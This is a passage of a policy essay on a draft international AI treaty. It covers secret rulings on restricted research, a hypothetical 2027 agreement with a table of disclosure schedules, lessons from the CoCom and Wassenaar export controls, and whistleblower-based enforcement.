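3. "Not approved" may mean that the method is dangerous, that the plan is too vague, or that the agency hasn't finished checking, so the answer reveals less.
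4. The agency can prosecute a researcher who goes ahead after a refusal or never applies, and both kinds of researcher had fair notice.

Researchers would hate this because it would give officials a great deal of power with little explanation and slow down harmless work. An independent judge with a security clearance should be able to hear appeals. Scher thinks automated review could be much faster than the approvals medical researchers already need, but warns that governments could use these controls for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

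Another weakness of the draft is that every member would send a representative to the office that classifies research. That office would accumulate the world's best collection of promising AI ideas, and if the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would each keep those ideas. The rulings should stay with the national agencies, which would tell the other members only how many plans they had refused in each area. China would then have to trust that the American agency was refusing the right plans, and vice versa. Inspectors could test this by reading a few plans on the agency's premises without taking copies.

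A public ban on broad areas of research would probably deter most researchers even if the private rulings leaked, because most want to obey the law and stay employed. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The ban should be published because it can discourage only people who know about it.

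### A worked example

Suppose the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea sign an agreement on 1 March 2027 that uses the draft's numbers. All five must follow the training limits and deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

The limit on training and the export ban start on the day of signing. Four months' notice would give developers time to finish one last huge run and buyers outside the agreement time to stock up, as Chinese buyers of Dutch chipmaking machines did. Each government would therefore need its domestic rules ready beforehand, which would require briefing a few legislators in confidence. Reporting duties can start later, on 1 July 2027, with registers of chips due 120 days after that, on 29 October.

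In the table, "legislature only" means a committee that hears the information in confidence.

| Term | Public | Members only | Legislature only | Release of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, members, how to withdraw | 1 March 2027 | Nothing | Side promises, such as a tariff cut | 1 March 2032 |
| Chips | Threshold and counting rules on 1 March 2027; national totals each January | Registers with sites and serial numbers | Its own country's register | Five years after a site closes |
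| Training runs | Limits on 1 March 2027; changes on the day they apply; numbers approved and refused each quarter | Size and purpose of each run | Reasons for refusals in its own country | Developer and size, a year after the run ends |
| Weight security | The standard, on 1 July 2027 | Pass or fail for each developer | Inspection reports on its own companies | No fixed date |
| Restricted research | Broad areas, approved techniques and appeals procedure on 1 March 2027 | Number of refusals in each area | A sample of refused plans from its own country | When the method becomes public; otherwise a review in 2037 |
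| Inspections | Country, date and result within 30 days | Full report | Report without intelligence sources | Edited report three years after the case closes |
| Incidents | Definition and deadline on 1 March 2027; a summary after the repair, or after one year at the latest | First report within 72 hours | Full reports on its own companies | Three years after the incident |
| Exceptions | Type of use and approximate size within 30 days | Full application | Company, conditions and anything given in return | Company's name after one year |

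The dates are guesses that negotiators would change. Suppose that in February 2028 a Japanese company applies to train a model for drug discovery with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. The members approve it on 20 March. By 19 April they publish a notice that they have allowed one medical run of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. A Korean competitor reads the notice and applies for the same treatment. American computer makers had no way to do this in 1989. A committee of the Japanese parliament already knows the company's name and the conditions, and everyone else learns the name on 20 March 2029.

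Who can block publication matters as much as the publication date. The draft's council acts by consensus, so if publication required a decision, either the United States or China could block it indefinitely, much as Russia blocks additions to the Wassenaar control list. If publication is automatic and only a unanimous vote can delay it, any member can prevent a delay. A member might use this power to embarrass another, but everyone would have known the date from the start.

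Disclosure to legislatures would be a stronger check in the United States than in China. A congressional committee can challenge a president, while China's National People's Congress does not act as an independent check on the Communist Party leadership. American officials might rightly complain that they faced scrutiny their Chinese counterparts escaped, but the committee would still serve its purpose of protecting Americans from their own government's bargains.

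Some governments may be willing to cooperate but unable to sign. The example agreement has no secret members, because nobody could verify that a hidden member was keeping its promises without drawing attention to it. China would object to membership for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, which could be entirely public.

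### Where export controls are a poor guide

When news of the 2023 chipmaking understanding leaked, the machines were still in the Netherlands. If model weights or a training method leak, the leak is itself the breach, and no government can recall what has leaked. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to guard a file of refused research more carefully than CoCom's members had to guard their list.

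Denial also starts late for AI. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of the developers had released the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can stop people from using those models. The draft tries to stop people from improving them much by limiting further training, and enforcing that limit depends on knowing where the chips are.

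Publishing the limit on AI training helps enforcement as well as fair notice, because an engineer can report an illegal training run only if she knows the limit. Rival firms were supposed to help police CoCom, but a training run looks much the same from outside a data centre as ordinary use of AI, so the people likely to notice a violation are the ones working on it. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

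AI systems may soon do most AI research. They are easy to copy and, as Scher points out, much harder to detect than human researchers, though governments can monitor them with fewer legal and moral objections. A system that can devise training methods could arrive at the forbidden ones without seeing the list, so keeping the research rulings secret would give less protection each year and the register of chips would matter more.
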